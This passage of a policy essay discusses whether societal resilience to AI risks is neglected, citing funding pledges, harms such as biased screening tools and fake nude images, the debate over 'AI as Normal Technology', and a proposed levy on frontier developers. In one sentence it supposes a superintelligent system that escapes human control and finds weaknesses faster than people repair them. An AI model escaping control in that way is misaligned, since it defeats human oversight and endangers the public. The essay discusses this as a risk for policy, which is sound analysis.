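The claim that resilience is neglected has some support. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* argues that there are detailed plans for building and aligning powerful AI but little discussion of preparing society for it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. But the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). If that money arrives, resilience may not be short of funds for long. However, when OpenAI first announced a commitment of that size in October 2025, the money was also meant to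 pay for health research.

Resilience has limits as a general answer. Backup systems do not help an applicant whom a biased tool rejects, or a woman whose colleagues have already seen a fake nude image of her. Resilience may also fail against the danger that most worries AI safety researchers, a superintelligent system that escapes human control. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) rejects the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent and expects people and organisations to stay in control, according to a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*. If that expectation is wrong, such a system could find new weaknesses faster than people can repair them, and governments would still need ways to prevent developers from building or releasing it.

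The experts in the Delphi survey judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but held the developers of general-purpose models and government bodies most responsible for addressing them. A hospital that buys its own backup system pays to protect itself from a danger that a developer may have increased. Governments could instead fund such preparations with a levy on the developers of the most capable models.
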